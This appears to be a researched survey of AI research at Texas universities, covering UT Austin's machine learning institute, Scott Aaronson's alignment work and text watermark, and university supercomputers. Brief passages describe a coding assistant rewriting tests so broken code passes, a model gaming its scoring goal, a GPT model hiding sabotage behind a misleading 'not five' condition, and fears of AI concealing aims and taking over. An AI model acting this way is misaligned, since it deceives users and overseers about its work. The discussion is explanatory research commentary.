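# AI Research and AI Safety at UT Austin and Other Texas Universities, Including the Work of Scott Aaronson

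## UT Austin's federal machine learning institute, 2020 to 2026

The University of Texas at Austin (UT Austin) and the Texas A&M University System run the largest public artificial intelligence (AI) research programs in Texas. Rice University, the University of Houston and the University of Texas at Dallas also do AI research. UT Austin leads a federal institute for the theory of machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from data instead of following hand-written rules. Much less of the state's research is on AI safety.

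AI safety is research and practice meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether through accident, misuse or loss of control. Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making an AI system pursue what people intend. Both differ from the ordinary engineering goal of making a model accurate and reliable, so that it gives correct answers and keeps giving them when the data are noisy or come from somewhere new. A program that reads medical scans well at one hospital and badly at the next is unreliable, and if doctors depend on it, that is a safety problem too. But the program isn't misaligned, because it is doing the intended task, only badly. A misaligned system can be very capable and still do something nobody wanted, as when a coding assistant rewrites the tests so that a broken program passes them.

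### Founding and partners

In August 2020 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, chose UT Austin to lead the NSF AI Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning (IFML), with $20 million over five years. UT Austin says IFML was one of the first seven institutes in a national program. NSF funded five of the seven, at a combined $100 million, according to the University of Washington's *New NSF AI Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning* (2020).

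Adam Klivans, the computer science professor who had led the bid, became director, and Alex Dimakis, an electrical engineer, became co-director. Their first partners were the University of Washington, Wichita State University and Microsoft Research. UT Austin announced at the time that Facebook, Netflix, YouTube, Dell Technologies and the city of Austin had agreed to apply the results. NSF's award abstract, which the grants database Grantome reproduces, describes a plan to develop mathematical tools for difficult perceptual tasks, such as recognizing objects in video, and to reduce engineers' trial and error in building models through better theory.

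UT Austin set up its Machine Learning Laboratory at the same time as IFML. Klivans directs both, and they share a building. The laboratory is the university's permanent base for machine learning research across departments, and it received a founding gift from the technology entrepreneurs Zaib and Amir Husain. IFML is a federal project within the laboratory, with a fixed term and partners elsewhere. Klivans is also a founder of UT's Center for Generative AI, according to ELICSIR's *Adam Klivans*.

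*Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning (IFML)*, an overview by Klivans, Dimakis and colleagues, describes the institute's work under its first grant on protein engineering, robots that navigate by sound as well as sight, medical imaging, and bias in image software. The bias project began with a program that sharpened a blurry photograph of Barack Obama into the face of a white man. Many researchers blamed the training photographs, which were mostly of white people. Dimakis's team found that the reconstruction method made the bias worse, and compared the problem to guessing coin flips. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a player who wants to win most often will always call heads, so an outcome that makes up 60% of the data makes up 100% of the answers. The team's remedy was to have the program draw its answer at random in proportion to the odds, which reproduces the bias in the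 data but does not amplify it.

IFML members also helped write the courses for an online master's degree in AI, priced at about $10,000, which drew more than 2,900 applications for its first class.

### Learning from damaged data

Much of IFML's best-known research concerns diffusion models, neural networks that make images by removing noise. To train one, researchers add random noise to real images, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that the picture disappears. The network estimates the clean image from the noisy one, and the researchers adjust the network to reduce its error. To make a new image, a user starts from pure noise, runs the network to get an estimate, moves the picture a small step toward that estimate, and repeats at a slightly lower noise level each time.

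This recipe needs clean images to check the estimates against. *Ambient Diffusion* (Daras, Shah and colleagues, including Klivans and Dimakis, 2023) showed how to do without them. Suppose that every training image has lost most of its pixels. If the researchers scored the network only on the pixels it can see, it could fill the gaps with anything without penalty. So they erase a few more pixels, give the network this further damaged image, and score it on all the pixels that survived the original damage, including the ones they just erased. The network cannot tell which missing pixels will be scored, so the best it can do is fill all of them well. The researchers compare this to a test on which students do not know which questions the teacher will grade.

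In symbols, let *x₀* be the clean image and *xₜ* the same image with noise added. *A* deletes the pixels that were missing from the start, and *Ã* deletes those and a few more. The network *h* learns by minimizing the average of

‖ *A* ( *h*(*Ã*, *Ãxₜ*) − *x₀* ) ‖²

Multiplying by *A* limits the score to pixels the researchers have. They proved that the network with the lowest average error gives the best estimate of the whole clean image from the damaged input, as long as every pixel has some chance of counting toward the score.

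The method still learned to produce reasonable images when every training image was missing 90% of its pixels. It also reduced memorization, which matters for privacy. After ordinary training on 3,000 celebrity photographs, an existing image generator often produced near copies of them. When the team removed 80% of the pixels and added noise, the generator still learned to draw faces, though somewhat less well, and did not copy the photographs.

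Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is a natural use for this. A scanner records an image as a set of spatial frequencies, line by line, and software turns them into a picture. Collecting only a quarter of the lines, an acceleration factor of 4, makes the scan much shorter, but the software must then infer the rest. Models that do this usually learn from complete scans, which are impossible to collect for some examinations. When a contrast agent is moving through the body, for instance, the picture changes before a full scan could finish. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) gives the same reason for training on incomplete scans alone.

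Aali, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Ambient Diffusion Posterior Sampling*, with support from IFML. They took five central slices from each of 2,000 brain scans in a public collection, for a total of 10,000 images. They deleted lines to imitate scans at acceleration factors of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and trained a separate model on each set. At every factor they deleted more lines, so the factor-2 model, for example, saw data at factor 3 and had to account for the data at factor 2. For comparison, they trained one model on the complete scans and others on scans that they had first repaired with a standard method that doesn't use deep learning.

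They first had the models generate new brain images and measured how much these differed statistically from real ones. A lower score means a closer match, and the model trained on complete scans scored 10.4.

| Acceleration of the training scans | Ambient training | Repair first, then ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.3 | 18.6 |
| 4 | 32.3 | 27.6 |
| 6 | 31.5 | 51.4 |
| 8 | 48.2 | 103.0 |

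Conventional repair worked better when the damage was mild, and ambient training worked better only when most of the data was missing. Each score was computed from only 100 generated images, so small differences between scores mean little.

The clinically useful test was to reconstruct an image from a new, incomplete scan. The model trained on complete scans did better at factors 2 and 4, but the ambient models did better at higher factors. At factor 8, they avoided obvious artifacts that the other model introduced. Aali and colleagues saw the same reversal with photographs and knew of no theory that explains why a model would gain from never having seen a whole image. They simulated the fast scans by removing data from complete ones, which is an easier test than real fast scans from a hospital would be.

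Later results from other methods support the same conclusion. *Measurement Score-Based MRI Reconstruction with Automatic Coil Sensitivity Estimation* (2025), which cites the ambient papers, came close to the quality of models trained on clean data. In *One Evaluation, Any Operating Point* (2026), a model for knee scans trained without any complete scans scored 39.93 decibels at factor 4, while its fully supervised counterpart scored 39.92 (higher is better). At factor 32, it scored 0.4 decibels lower than the supervised model.

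### Bad data of unknown kinds

The 2023 method works only if the researchers know exactly how the data were damaged, and photographs from the web have many kinds of faults that nobody can describe with a formula. *Ambient Diffusion Omni*, by Daras, Klivans and colleagues (2025), avoids this requirement. Giannis Daras, the first author, had by then moved from UT Austin to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). With enough noise added, a blurry photograph and a sharp one look alike. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the two apart, found the noise level at which it began to fail, and used the blurry photographs only above that level. The method works better for blur, which destroys fine detail, than for fog or shifted colors, which remain detectable under a lot of noise.

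At low noise, the same team instead relied on the fact that cleaning up a slightly noisy image takes only a small patch of context, so a model can learn about dog fur from a patch of cat fur. Adding cat pictures to a small set of dog pictures improved the generated dogs, reducing the same kind of statistical distance from 12.08 to 8.92. The team ran its experiments on a UT Austin computing cluster, but its acknowledgments list other grants and not IFML's, so the link to the institute's director is clearer than any link to the institute's funding.

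In *Ambient Dataloops* (2026), Rodriguez-Munoz, Daspit and colleagues, again including Klivans, added a second pass. They used the trained model to partly clean the bad images, labeled the results as still somewhat noisy, and trained again. In one test they heavily blurred 90% of a standard set of small photographs and left 10% intact. Training on the intact tenth alone gave a distance of 8.79, and treating all the images as equally good gave 45.32. The 2025 method reached 6.08, and one extra pass lowered that to 5.36. Cleaning too far made the model worse because it began to learn from its own mistakes. The team also used the method to design proteins, which no laboratory has yet made. It raised the diversity of the designs by 14.3% and reduced the number that seemed physically feasible by 0.2%.

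The idea has since spread beyond Texas and beyond images. Kleutgens, Tec and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Discrete Diffusion*, applied it to text and protein sequences, where they had to reverse it. A single word can reveal a document's subject even when most of the others are hidden, so they used loosely related data only at low noise. With 197 examples from one protein family, their method nearly doubled the share of generated proteins that were new, likely to fold and still in the family.

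### The 2025 renewal

NSF renewed IFML in July 2025 with another $20 million over five years, UT Austin News reported in *UT Expands Research on AI Accuracy and Reliability*. The grant was part of a $100 million round, in partnership with Capital One and Intel, for five institutes and a hub to connect them. Davidson (2025), in *UT to Lead the Next Gen of AI*, calls IFML one of only five institutes to win renewed funding, but NSF lists just three of the five as members of the 2020 group.

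The new grant moves the institute toward generative AI for medicine and biology. NSF wants it to extend generative models to protein engineering and clinical imaging, and to develop methods for noisy data that make models reliable enough for health care. UT Austin News expects the research to help develop new drugs and improve diagnosis. It says the institute will also study how best to train and fine-tune large models, how to make deep networks robust and interpretable, and how to transfer a model from one field to another. The partners now include Stanford, Caltech, Boston College, UC Berkeley and UCLA. Klivans has committed the institute to releasing its models and algorithms openly.

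UT Austin also hosts a second NSF-backed institute, the NSF-Simons AI Institute for Cosmic Origins, which applies AI to astronomy.

### How far this is safety research

Klivans calls robustness and safety core priorities, according to UC San Diego's *Learning Beyond the Data*, and asks how to trust a model in a setting other than the one it learned in. This is a question of reliability, and it becomes one of safety when a wrong answer could injure someone, as in MRI. Klivans and colleagues point out that models trained to turn measurements directly into images do very well in controlled tests but break down on different scanners or patients.

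The institute's aims are closer to AI safety where they concern sabotage. AI Institutes' *IFML*, a profile on the national program's website, mentions algorithms that can recover when adversaries manipulate datasets. Safety researchers do worry about poisoned training data, but the ambient experiments at UT Austin offer little evidence about it, because they used blur, erased pixels and skipped scan lines, which nobody designed to fool a model. *ADG* (2025) is nearer to the concern, since it extends the method to repairing corrupted records from which an agent learns how to act. The institute and safety researchers also share an interest in interpretability, the study of what a neural network computes by examining its weights and internal activity. Alignment researchers use it to look for aims that a model's answers do not reveal.

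Alignment is a different subject, but a small version of the problem can appear in medical imaging. *One Evaluation, Any Operating Point*, which is not an IFML project, describes a model that chose which measurements a scanner should take and was scored on how well it predicted held-back measurements. The model chose measurements in clumps, because a missing point is easy to predict when its neighbors are known. Its score was excellent, but its images were worse than those from a standard scanning pattern on all 150 test volumes. More or cleaner data would not have helped, because the model was scored on the wrong goal.

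The aims that NSF and UT Austin set out for IFML in 2020 and 2025 do not include preventing that kind of failure in highly capable systems, or keeping control of them if it happens. UT Austin faculty who study alignment do so mainly in other groups. NSF had distinguished the subjects before the institute existed. Its call for proposals listed "Trustworthy AI" and "Foundations of Machine Learning" as separate themes among six, according to Campus Technology's *NSF Creates AI-Powered Innovation Program* (2019).

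## Scott Aaronson at OpenAI, 2022 to 2024, and what became of his text watermark

Scott Aaronson, UT Austin's best-known researcher in AI safety, came to the subject from quantum computing. He is a theoretical computer scientist and the founding director of the university's Quantum Information Center. He taught at MIT for nine years before moving to Texas, according to SXSW's *Scott Aaronson*. He works in computational complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or communication a problem requires, and has mostly applied it to what quantum computers can and cannot do.

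In June 2022 Aaronson announced on his blog, in a post titled *OpenAI!*, that he was taking a year's leave to work at OpenAI, which would release ChatGPT that November. He planned to stay in Austin for most of the year and keep 30% of his time for his quantum group. OpenAI wanted to know what complexity theory could contribute to alignment, and he wrote that he didn't know either. The offer grew out of an exchange on his blog, where readers had asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment and he had replied that he would need a technical question he might be able to answer. Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI, saw the exchange and wrote to ask whether he was serious.

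### Weak verifiers and strong provers

OpenAI's interest was based on theorems about checking the work of someone far more powerful than you. The best known, IP = PSPACE, dates from 1990. In it, a verifier with modest computing power puts a clever series of random questions to an untrusted prover with unlimited power. This lets the verifier learn the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation would take longer than the age of the universe. A lying prover has only a tiny chance of fooling the verifier.

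On Filan's podcast about AI safety research (Filan, 2023), Aaronson imagined an alien that is unbeatable at chess. The alien could also prove to us that White can always force a win, if that is true, in a short conversation that required only small calculations on our side. The method translates the logic of the game, made up of ANDs, ORs and NOTs, into polynomials. Two different polynomials of modest degree agree at only a few points, so a prover who lies about one must be wrong almost everywhere, and a check at a random point will probably expose the lie.

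OpenAI hoped to put a human in the verifier's place and an AI in the prover's. One version is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei have advocated. Two AI systems try to refute each other, and a person who could not have judged either one alone decides which has the better case. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, from November 2022, Aaronson compared this to listening to physicists. He doesn't know what to believe when one tells him about Euclidean wormholes, but he can judge a little better when two disagree. Christiano had been Aaronson's student at MIT before helping to start OpenAI's safety group, and Aaronson gives him much of the credit for bringing complexity theory into AI safety.

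Aaronson could not turn the analogy into a result. The chess proof works because "White can force a win" is a mathematical statement, which the verifier can rewrite as algebra. In his October 2025 talk *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson asks how anyone would do the same for "this AI will be nice and will do what I want", and suggests that stating this mathematically is most of the problem. A human judge can listen to a debate without a mathematical statement, but then the theorems no longer guarantee that the honest side wins. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, used to ask Aaronson on weekly calls for a mathematical definition of an AI loving humanity, and Aaronson had no progress to report.

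### "Reform AI alignment"

He had more success with smaller problems, which is where he thinks the field should start. Aaronson had known people who worried about AI catastrophe since about 2006 but had kept his distance from them. He never thought superhuman AI was impossible, but he saw no way to make progress on controlling it. In *Reform AI Alignment* (2023), a set of slides, he argued that science needs either experiments or a clear mathematical theory, because researchers need something outside themselves to show them they are wrong. Quantum computing had a precise theory decades before it had interesting machines, and deep learning has plenty of data but little theory. Alignment had neither theory nor experiments until models such as GPT-3 gave researchers something to test.

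An earlier blog post with the same title, from November 2022, contrasts this "Reform" position with an "Orthodox" one that Aaronson associates with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. People in the Orthodox camp most fear an AI that hides its aims and then takes over, perhaps within hours or days, and they expect to learn little about it from present models. Reformers worry at least as much about people misusing powerful AI. They expect the danger to build slowly enough for informed people to see it coming, and they want support from the public and mainstream science.

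Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, answered the post point by point in its comments. He thought half of the eight contrasts misdescribed the Orthodox, who he said would love to have the help of mainstream science if it moved quickly enough. He agreed that real-world evidence was hard to get, and said this was a main reason for their pessimism, since people have a terrible record of solving problems without it. But he asked how an image generator's failures could show which methods would work on an AI capable of deceiving its testers.

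In the interview with Filan, Aaronson answered that he expects deception to improve gradually, as other skills have, so researchers will see clumsy attempts first. He mentioned that someone had asked a GPT model for a sorting program that secretly mistreated the number five. The model wrote a condition that tested for five but named it "not five". Aaronson granted that if competent deception arrived all at once, the Orthodox would be right that the problem looks impossible.

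### The end of the leave

Aaronson's leave was planned for one year but lasted two. By May 2024, Sutskever and Leike, who had recruited and supervised him, had resigned, and OpenAI was dividing up their Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much more capable than people. Aaronson belonged to that team. In *Openness on OpenAI*, he wrote that his leave was due to end that summer anyway and that he would spend the remaining months on AI safety, for example by trying to get his watermark deployed. He regretted avoiding the subject for 15 years, and planned to recruit students and seek grants for it at UT Austin, where he has since built a group.

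Aaronson defended his OpenAI colleagues. He wrote that in two years there he had never found a smoke-filled room where people laughed at those who took safety seriously, though he had mostly dealt with the safety staff. One commenter replied that technology companies often keep a "science project" going to placate valued researchers. Aaronson thought it fair to ask whether good intentions could survive bad incentives, and his main project at OpenAI became a test of this question.

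### How the watermark works

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in AI-generated text that someone with a secret key can detect. Aaronson worked out his scheme in the fall of 2022, before ChatGPT's release. He had noticed that cheating on essays, mass propaganda and impersonation all depend on hiding the AI's part in the writing.

Instead of using a watermark, OpenAI could have stored everything its models wrote and looked up suspicious passages, but answering such queries might reveal what other customers were doing. It could also have trained another AI to recognize AI-written text. Early detectors of that kind flagged parts of the Bible and the Declaration of Independence as AI-written, and Aaronson expected detection to get harder as models' writing became more like human writing.

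His scheme uses the randomness that language models already have. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Aaronson left the probabilities alone and changed how the software draws the token.

The new draw relies on a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key and can be recomputed by anyone with it. Its input is the last few tokens of the text plus one candidate for the next token. Call the candidate's probability *pᵢ*, and call the function's output, a number between 0 and 1, *rᵢ*. The software picks the token with the largest value of

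*rᵢ*^(1/*pᵢ*)

Suppose that only two tokens are possible:

| Token | Probability *p* | Pseudorandom number *r* | *r*^(1/*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.315 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.572 |

The second token is chosen here, although the model gave it a lower probability. The function would return different numbers after a different sequence of words, and over many such choices the first token would be chosen 60% of the time.

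To see why, write *uᵢ* for *rᵢ*^(1/*pᵢ*). Since *rᵢ* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that *uᵢ* is below some value *x* is *x*^*pᵢ*, and its probability density at *x* is therefore *pᵢx*^(*pᵢ* − 1). Token *i* wins with the value *x* if all the other tokens fall below *x*. The other probabilities add up to 1 − *pᵢ*, so the chance of that is *x*^(1 − *pᵢ*). Multiplying the two gives

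*pᵢx*^(*pᵢ* − 1) × *x*^(1 − *pᵢ*) = *pᵢ*

The *x* cancels, and adding up over all values from 0 to 1 leaves *pᵢ*. To a reader without the key, each token appears exactly as often as the model's probabilities specify.

This guarantee covers one choice at a time. When the same few words recur, the function returns the same numbers, so someone who collected enough output might notice the pattern. Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir later fixed this with a stronger scheme.

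The detector needs only the text and the key, not the prompt or the model's probabilities, which someone checking an essay doesn't have. It recomputes *r* for each token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − *r*), which is large when *r* is close to 1. In unmarked text the *r* values are evenly spread, and the score averages 1 per token. In marked text the chosen tokens tend to have high values of *r*, which raises the average. If every token was an even choice among *k* options, the average is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*, or 1.5 for two options.

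A watermarked passage of 100 tokens, each chosen from two equally likely options, therefore scores about 150, while unmarked text of the same length scores about 100. The standard deviation for 100 unmarked tokens is 10, so the gap is five standard deviations. Fewer than one in 100,000 unmarked passages would score that high by chance.

Some text cannot carry a watermark under this formula. When only one token is possible, the formula picks it whatever its *r*, and its score averages 1, as in unmarked text. A list of the first 200 prime numbers, for example, offers almost no choices. Aaronson proved that the number of tokens the detector needs grows with 1/*δ*², where *δ* is the average entropy per token, a measure of how open the choices are. Text with half the entropy therefore needs to be about four times as long. Each tenfold cut in the error rate adds only a fixed number of tokens. Jan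 Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a prototype that could usually get a reasonable signal from a few hundred tokens.

Code is a harder case. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, a post from late August 2026, Aaronson expects most programs to contain plenty of free choices, such as variable names and spacing. A reader objected that many teams use software that standardizes spacing and that AI models copy the naming habits of existing code. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) is closer to the reader's view and says that code generally carries a weaker mark than other writing.

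Small edits do little to weaken the watermark, because the score adds up evidence from many short runs of tokens and an inserted word spoils only the runs that include it. Translation and heavy rewriting replace most of the runs, which weakens or removes the watermark. Researchers are trying to mark the ideas instead of the words, but Aaronson cites a result by Boaz Barak and colleagues suggesting that no text watermark can be foolproof.

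The watermark's key also has to stay secret. If OpenAI published it, anyone could check a text for the watermark, but a cheater could keep editing a text until the detector found no watermark, and an enemy could add the watermark to text that OpenAI's models didn't generate.

### Why OpenAI held it back

OpenAI never deployed the scheme. According to BGR, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2024 that the tool had been ready for about a year and was 99.9% effective. OpenAI's surveys found that people worldwide favored a detection tool by four to one, according to *Journal* figures quoted by Willison (2024). But BGR says the surveys also found that about a third of ChatGPT users would have stopped using the chatbot if OpenAI had deployed the tool.

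OpenAI said publicly that translating or rewording a text could defeat the watermark, and that watermarking might stigmatize people who use AI to write in a second language, Tom's Guide reported in *Watch out, students!*. Both concerns are real, but Aaronson says the leadership worried mostly about losing customers to a competitor that did not watermark. He saw this as a collective-action problem that a law covering every company could solve. He had hoped California would pass one, but the state's rules covered images, audio and video, but not text.

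### Google, the European Union and Anthropic

Google DeepMind put a text watermark called SynthID-Text into its Gemini models without a law requiring it. The software draws several candidate tokens using the model's probabilities, then runs a knockout tournament in which keyed pseudorandom scores decide each match. Aaronson's method instead compares every possible token in a single step. The tournament can preserve the model's probabilities because every candidate is drawn from them and the scores don't depend on the tokens' meaning. Google also described a variant that gives up some quality to make the watermark easier to detect.

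The European Union enacted the law that Aaronson wanted. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has required providers to make AI output "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated" (quoted in The Scholarly Kitchen's *We Can Now Track AI Generated Content*, 2026). A voluntary code of practice on how to comply calls for an imperceptible watermark in any text of 200 tokens or more, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). The European Commission says about 190 organizations had signed the code by the end of July.

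Anthropic announced a text watermark for its Claude models on August 14. The watermark uses a version of SynthID-Text, and Anthropic traces this family of methods to Aaronson's 2022 proposal. New Claude models carry the mark worldwide because Anthropic had no durable way to limit it to Europe. Anthropic has since extended it to many older models. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that the mark may be unreliable on six of these older models if a developer changes the settings that control randomness.

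Teachers gain little from a watermark they can't check. Google makes people apply for its detector, and Aaronson calls the company stingy about granting access. In August 2026 he understood that anyone would be able to check for Claude's watermark, but so far Anthropic offers detection only in a private preview. Regulators, police, news organizations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organizations, EU civil society groups and some businesses can apply, and Anthropic plans to widen access. Aaronson has mainly been sending colleagues who want to catch cheating to Pangram, a commercial detector that looks for patterns typical of AI prose and doesn't need a watermark key.

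OpenAI announced its support for the code in June 2026 and was already using Google's SynthID in images. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* describes text marking as work in progress. It promises to add such measures but does not announce that ChatGPT's writing already carries them. Even if every large company complies, people can still run models that don't mark their output on their own computers.

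### Two objections

Writers immediately complained that the watermark would damage Claude's prose. 404 Media's *Anthropic's Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care* objected to the idea that a company could swap synonyms without changing what a sentence means. John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, doubted that anyone could hide a signal in word choice without affecting the meaning.

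Aaronson replied that there is no original text to damage, because the software chooses one of many possible texts by chance even without a watermark. In the example above, the second token has a 40% chance with or without the watermark. Google also watermarked part of Gemini's traffic as a test and found no statistically significant change in users' ratings.

The critics would have a better case against watermarks that change what the model tends to write. One common method does this by sorting the possible tokens into a green list and a red list at each step and raising the probability of the green ones. Goldwasser, in *LLM Watermarking*, puts Aaronson's scheme in a separate, unbiased class. Language models chose words by random draw before anyone watermarked them, though 404 Media is right that human writers don't.

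The other objection is that detecting AI text doesn't measure what a person contributed. If a scholar develops an argument in Spanish and has Claude translate it, the English text is fully watermarked, because Claude chose every word. If a student takes a thesis and an outline from Claude but writes the essay herself, the essay has no watermark. When Claude proofreads a text, it usually contributes too few words for the watermark to be detected.

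Anthropic concedes that the mark shows only that Claude was probably involved, and can't distinguish writing from heavy editing. That may be enough for a spam campaign, where the question is whether a machine produced the text. A university first has to decide what help it allows. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* welcomes the new marks but argues that people also need a shared understanding of them. Without one, a teacher could treat the translated paper as fraud and never question the student's essay.

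## The growth of computing power at UT Austin and Texas A&M, 2024 to 2026

Few universities own enough computers to train a large AI model. UT Austin keeps most of its machines at the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), which opened in 2001 and serves researchers across the country. About 40,000 people use TACC each year, on some 3,000 projects, according to *An Update on the NSF Leadership Class Computing Facility* (2026) by Dan Stanzione, TACC's executive director. He put its federal funding for 2025 at $90 million, while UT Austin's base budget contributed $2.4 million.

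Texas researchers apply to TACC for an allocation, which is a share of a machine's time, and academics in other states apply through an NSF program called ACCESS. Texas Tech University and Texas A&M, among others, also get time by investing in the center. Researchers with an allocation still have to wait, because the machines are almost always full. Users submit a new job every 7.5 seconds on average, and each job can run for up to 48 hours. Waiting is the most common complaint, and Stanzione estimates that eliminating it would take 80,000 servers and $2 billion in hardware.

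TACC built Frontera, its main machine of the early 2020s, for scientific simulation. NSF awarded $60 million for it in 2018, according to UCLA IDRE. It opened in 2019 with 8,368 servers based on central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips found in every computer. It had only 360 graphics processing units (GPUs), which are used to train and run most AI models. GPUs suit neural networks because they do thousands of simple calculations at once. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, UT Austin had the fastest supercomputer at any American university but few of the GPUs that AI researchers wanted.

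### Vista and the Center for Generative AI

UT Austin began to change this in January 2024, when it launched the Center for Generative AI with a cluster of 600 Nvidia H100 GPUs. The center belongs to the Machine Learning Laboratory and focuses on biology, health care, computer vision and language, according to UT Austin's *New Texas Center Will Create Generative AI Computing Cluster*. Dimakis, IFML's co-director, was the center's first director. TACC put the GPUs in a new machine called Vista, which entered regular service that summer.

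UT System researchers apply for Vista through the center. Everyone else applies through the pilot of the National AI Research Resource. This federal program connects American researchers and teachers with computing, data and training from agencies and companies (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026, *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*).

TACC then added 72 GPUs from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. *UT Austin Becomes an AI Research Powerhouse with NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Davidson, 2025) calls them the first Blackwell GPUs running at any university.

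In late 2025 the university announced that the center would grow to more than 1,000 GPUs, with $20 million from the Texas Legislature covering part of the cost. UT News' *UT Doubles Size of One of World's Most Powerful AI Computing Hubs* says the center's GPUs are only for UT faculty and students, whereas outside researchers can use much of UT's other AI hardware. Exclusive access gives UT researchers a considerable advantage, because training a large model can use hundreds of GPUs at once, and a shared national machine rarely has that many free.

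### Horizon

The largest addition is Horizon, Frontera's successor. NSF awarded UT Austin $457 million in 2024 for a national computing facility with Horizon at its center. TACC installed it in a data center in Round Rock, north of Austin, where 28 racks hold 144 GPUs each. Each rack weighs about 6,000 pounds and draws about 215 kilowatts. Stanzione expected the whole system to need about 13 megawatts, roughly twice what Frontera used.

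For much of 2025 it was unclear whether the federal government would pay for the Texas facility. NSF had requested $154 million for it, but the Trump administration defunded the agency's construction budget that year, Physics Today reported. The administration also proposed cutting NSF's total budget for fiscal 2026 by 56%. Stanzione warned in May that the building "could potentially just stay a shell", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). In September, TACC stopped taking some applications for Frontera because it could not guarantee that either Frontera or Horizon would be available for a full year.

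The project survived a 2026 budget request that would have cut NSF by more than half. NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress* still included $201 million for the facility. Axios' *University of Texas beefs up supercomputing* reported that officials were no longer worried by the time installation began. In February, The Daily Texan (2026) reported that the project had received $247 million and that NSF's contribution for fiscal 2026 was $72 million, well under the $201 million requested.

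All of Horizon's roughly 4,000 Blackwell GPUs were running by July 2026, and TACC opened the machine to early users in November. Applicants must show that their problem needs a machine of this size and that they can use it effectively, according to TACC's *LCCF Allocations*. The second phase, due by early 2027, will add about 8,000 CPUs.

Horizon will be slower at conventional science than TACC first planned. The Next Platform's *TACC's "Horizon" Supercomputer Sets The Pace For Academic Science* reported in November 2025 that the planned peak had dropped from 400 petaflops (quadrillions of calculations per second) to 300, and suggested rising GPU costs as a possible reason. A year later, *Horizon Opens to Early Users* (Yarbrough, 2026) projected a peak of 180 petaflops for the complete system. Horizon's expected speed on AI work stayed at 20,000 petaflops throughout 2026.

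### Texas A&M's machines and AI programs

The Texas A&M University System announced its own AI supercomputer, VISION, in February 2025. It cost $45 million and has 760 Nvidia H200 GPUs, according to the system's *Texas A&M System Home to Nation's Fastest University Supercomputer*. VISION tripled the university system's computing capacity. Researchers at all 12 A&M universities and eight state agencies can now apply to use it.

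Drug discovery has been the main early use. In one project, researchers screened more than 10 million compounds in about a week. According to Stevens (2026), in *Molecular discovery speeds up at Texas A&M supercomputing*, Vince Kellen, the A&M System's chief information officer, expects much of the work on its new clusters to involve molecules and says a research program that used to take five months now takes a week. Materials engineering and fluid dynamics come next. Texas A&M Stories' *Texas A&M supercomputer named most powerful among US universities* (2026) also lists robots for rough terrain, forecasts of cyberattacks and early detection of Alzheimer's disease.

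The state is paying for a second cluster, IGNITE, which Dell will install in a commercial data center in Dallas with GPUs from AMD, Nvidia's main rival. Texas A&M Engineering (2026) plans to use it for language models, manufacturing, robotics and defense research. Projects with different security requirements will share the hardware under "zero trust" controls, which check every request for access instead of trusting anyone already inside the network.

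Defense also shapes much of A&M's AI research. The university's *Advancing AI for National Impact* describes a National Security AI Institute that gives federal agencies "explainable and mission-ready" AI, and a program on "Robust AI", systems that withstand deliberate attacks and keep working when communications fail. A&M has tested pilotless helicopters with the Pentagon's research agency, partly to fight wildfires. Its CLARKE software turns drone footage of a disaster area into a damage map within minutes. In a separate proposal, A&M offers to lead a national AI institute for security and defense, with certificate programs to train workers.

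The Texas A&M Institute of Data Science teaches what the university calls responsible AI, which means building ethics and governance into the design of systems. A&M also developed a framework called ARMOR with Nvidia and other companies. It gives organizations a common vocabulary for managing the security risks of AI, including risks to the models. The university says it is directing the rollout of House Bill 3512, a Texas law on AI training and governance standards at state agencies.

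### Which university has more

In late 2025 UT Austin said that it had the most AI computing power in academia. In June 2026 Texas A&M said that VISION was the most powerful university supercomputer in the United States, because it ranked 66th in the world on the TOP500 list, the highest of any American university's machine.

TOP500 ranks computers twice a year by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations. The test uses 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 decimal digits. Scientists need that precision for simulations such as weather forecasts, where small rounding errors can grow over millions of steps. Neural networks can work with much less precise numbers, because an answer depends on billions of small contributions and training can compensate for some of the error. AI researchers therefore often use 16-bit numbers, with two or three reliable digits, and sometimes run trained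 models with 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values.

Chips do far more low-precision calculations per second than 64-bit ones. Horizon's GPUs have a peak of 140 petaflops at 64 bits, 20,000 at 16 bits and 80,000 at 4 bits. The ratio depends on the chip, so the TOP500, which ranks machines by 64-bit speed, can order them differently from a ranking for AI work. The Next Platform notes that one model of Blackwell GPU has about 40 times the 64-bit speed of another, and that the slower model is suitable only for running AI models. A university that bought the slower model would have a machine that is fast for AI work but ranks low on the TOP500.

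A separate benchmark, HPL-MxP, allows lower-precision calculations, which insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) describes as crucial for AI. *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), from the Russian publisher Открытые системы, reports that El Capitan, a US government supercomputer, reached 1,809 petaflops on the main test and 16,700 on HPL-MxP.

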